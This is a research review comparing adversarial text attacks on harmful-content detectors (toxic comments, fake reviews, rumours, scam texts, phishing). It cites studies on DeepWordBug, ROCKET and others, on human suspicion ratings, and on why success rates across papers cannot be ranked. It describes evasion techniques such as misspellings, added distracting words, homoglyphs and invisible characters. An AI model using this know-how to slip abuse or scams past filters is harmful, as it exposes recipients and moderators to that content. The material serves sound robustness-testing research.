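A fake review may work even if no human reads it, but an insult has to hurt or intimidate, a rumour has to be believable, and a scam has to persuade someone to act.

Chen and colleagues asked people whether altered texts still conveyed their harmful meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 meant that the meaning had become ambiguous. DeepWordBug's altered fake reviews scored 2.00 at both setting 5 and setting 25, while its altered toxic texts scored 1.45 and 1.03. Heavier editing fooled the detector more often but also damaged more of the insults. The study doesn't include a similar rating for spam.

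Researchers disagree about whether a realistic attack has to go unnoticed. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that edits producing invalid words are unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers can easily spot them. It accepts such edits mainly as a way to make models more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also requires attacks to be imperceptible, but measures this automatically because asking people is expensive.

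The requirement that changes be imperceptible comes from image recognition, where an attack can change pixels without any visible difference. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* says that text has no exact equivalent, because two texts are indistinguishable only if they are identical. Homoglyphs and invisible characters complicate that claim, because they change the text that software receives while the reader may see no difference. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks that try to preserve a text's appearance from those that try to preserve its meaning.

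Chen and colleagues argue that attacks in security research don't always need to be imperceptible. Someone posting abuse wants to get it past the filter and have people understand it, and visible misspellings needn't prevent either. The researchers therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes, fluency and correct grammar. They also argue that tests should give the attacker only the detector's decision and include simple attacks that need no expertise.

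They also criticise the usual choice of tasks. All eleven earlier attack papers in their survey tested sentiment analysis, but only three included fake news or hate speech. A year earlier, Alsmadi and colleagues published a table of nine character-level attacks. Two target toxicity detection and one targets fake news, but none is listed specifically for spam or phishing.

Chen and colleagues built ROCKET to represent a simple real-world attack. It makes random character edits and adds distracting words. It succeeded on 72% of toxic tweets, and its toxic texts scored 1.98 out of 2 for preserving the harmful meaning. But it changed or added an average of 1,083 characters per tweet, far more than an ordinary tweet can hold. An attack can therefore meet all three of their main goals and still be too long to post. On emails, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of the time in one spam collection and 6.5%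 in the other.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), accept that some attacks can be visible, but argue that suspicion matters when a human reader has to believe the text, such as a phishing email or fake review. An earlier framework listed non-suspicion as a requirement separate from meaning, grammar and overlap with the original. Tonni and colleagues add degrees of suspicion, since a typo may look like a human mistake while a bizarre synonym looks machine-made.

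Raters gave 3,715 scores to film-review sentences, from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the text unaided) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). Original sentences averaged 2.05, and those misspelt by the Pruthi attack averaged 2.55. Misspellings therefore raised suspicion, more than the word replacements made by TextFooler (2.24) but less than those made by BAE (2.68).

The three raters gave the same score to only 43 of the 315 sentences they all rated. In a smaller survey, where participants were told that most sentences had been altered, the average scores rose to 2.42 for originals and 2.70 for misspelt sentences. People who expect deception may therefore become suspicious of genuine texts too.

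These ratings don't measure how many people would fall for a misspelt scam. The sentences were film reviews, and someone can think that a person wrote a message without trusting that person. A more direct test would be to ask recipients whether they believed a message and would act on it.

The two positions overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally, and they object mainly to giving naturalness the same priority in every test. For abuse, researchers should check that the insult survives the edits, while for scams they also need to know whether the edits make recipients suspicious. *Q-FAKER* (2025) combines the two approaches by using four of the tasks that Chen and colleagues proposed while still measuring similarity, fluency and grammar.

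### The tasks compared

Table entries in plain type are measurements, and those in italics are inferences from how the task works. Each measurement applies only to the detectors tested.

| Difference | Reviews | Toxic comments | Rumours | Scam text messages | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of evidence | One edit cost BERT 49% of its correct labels | One swear word raised scores to 68–85% | *Stock news phrases may matter* | *Some apps depend on keywords* | Links, HTML tags and capitals mattered |
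| One-sided goal | *No, attackers may want either error* | *Yes* | Success was 56% on caught rumours, 23% on all threads | *Yes* | *Yes* |
| Average length | 19–231 words | 14–84 words | 253 words | *Under 30 words in one SMS* | 31 words after cleaning |
| Payload | *None* | *Usually none* | *The claim must stay recognisable* | *Link or phone number* | *Link, attachment or reply address* |
| Evidence outside the text | *Reviewer's history* | *Earlier comments* | *Other people's replies, spread, sources* | *Sender and network data* | *Headers and link destinations* |
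| Noise in ordinary text | *Moderate* | Over 600,000 spelling variants collected | *High* | *High* | *Lower in business mail* |
| Channel | *Few limits* | *Few limits* | *Limits on post length* | Homoglyphs and invisible characters displayed correctly | *HTML can hide characters* |
| Cost of a false alarm | *One review counted wrongly* | *Moderator's time or lost speech* | *True news held back* | *Missed login code or bank alert* | *Missed business email* |
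| Effect on the reader | *None needed if software counts the review* | *The insult must hurt* | *The claim must be believable* | *The recipient must trust the sender* | *The recipient must trust the sender* |

Much of the table is in italics, particularly in the rows where scams differ most from reviews. Researchers have measured how edits change labels far more often than they have measured how a payload, outside evidence or a suspicious recipient limits an attack.

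### Why success rates from different papers can't be ranked

Results for DeepWordBug show that ranking datasets by how easy they are to attack can be misleading. Asthana and colleagues found Wikipedia comments slightly easier to attack than tweets, with success rates of 79% and 76%. Chen and colleagues found tweets much easier, with a success rate of 85% at setting 25, compared with 58% for comments. The two papers appear to have used the same two collections, since the average text lengths and shares of toxic texts nearly match.

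The range is even wider for email. DeepWordBug almost never succeeded against BERT on spam emails, but it succeeded 97% of the time against logistic regression on phishing emails. The spam emails averaged about 310 words, compared with 31 for the phishing emails after cleaning. In the spam test, the attacker saw only labels, and in the phishing test, the classifier averaged each email's word vectors. Because of these differences, the gap can't show that phishing is easier to disguise than other spam.

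Papers also use different measures. Chai and colleagues list ten earlier results that use five: accuracy, F1, AUC, attack success rate, and accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it. Some of these are easy to convert. If accuracy falls from 91.8% to 13.1% and the texts misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, the attack success rate is 1 − 13.1 ÷ 91.8, or about 86%. Converting a fall in F1 from 82% to 44% requires the numbers of missed texts and false alarms.

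Even two attack success rates may count different kinds of error, or include attacks that destroyed the meaning they were supposed to preserve.

Two detectors for the same task can also react differently to the same text if they use different models. Salman and colleagues cite research which found that whether an edit that fools one model also fools another depends more on tokenisation than on the network's design or size.

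To compare tasks fairly, researchers would need to use the same model design, text cleaning, attack, edit limit and access to the detector for every task. They would start with harmful texts that the detector had caught and report recall before and after the attack, along with false alarms on harmless texts edited in the same way. They would also need to ask readers whether the edited harmful texts still had their intended effect.
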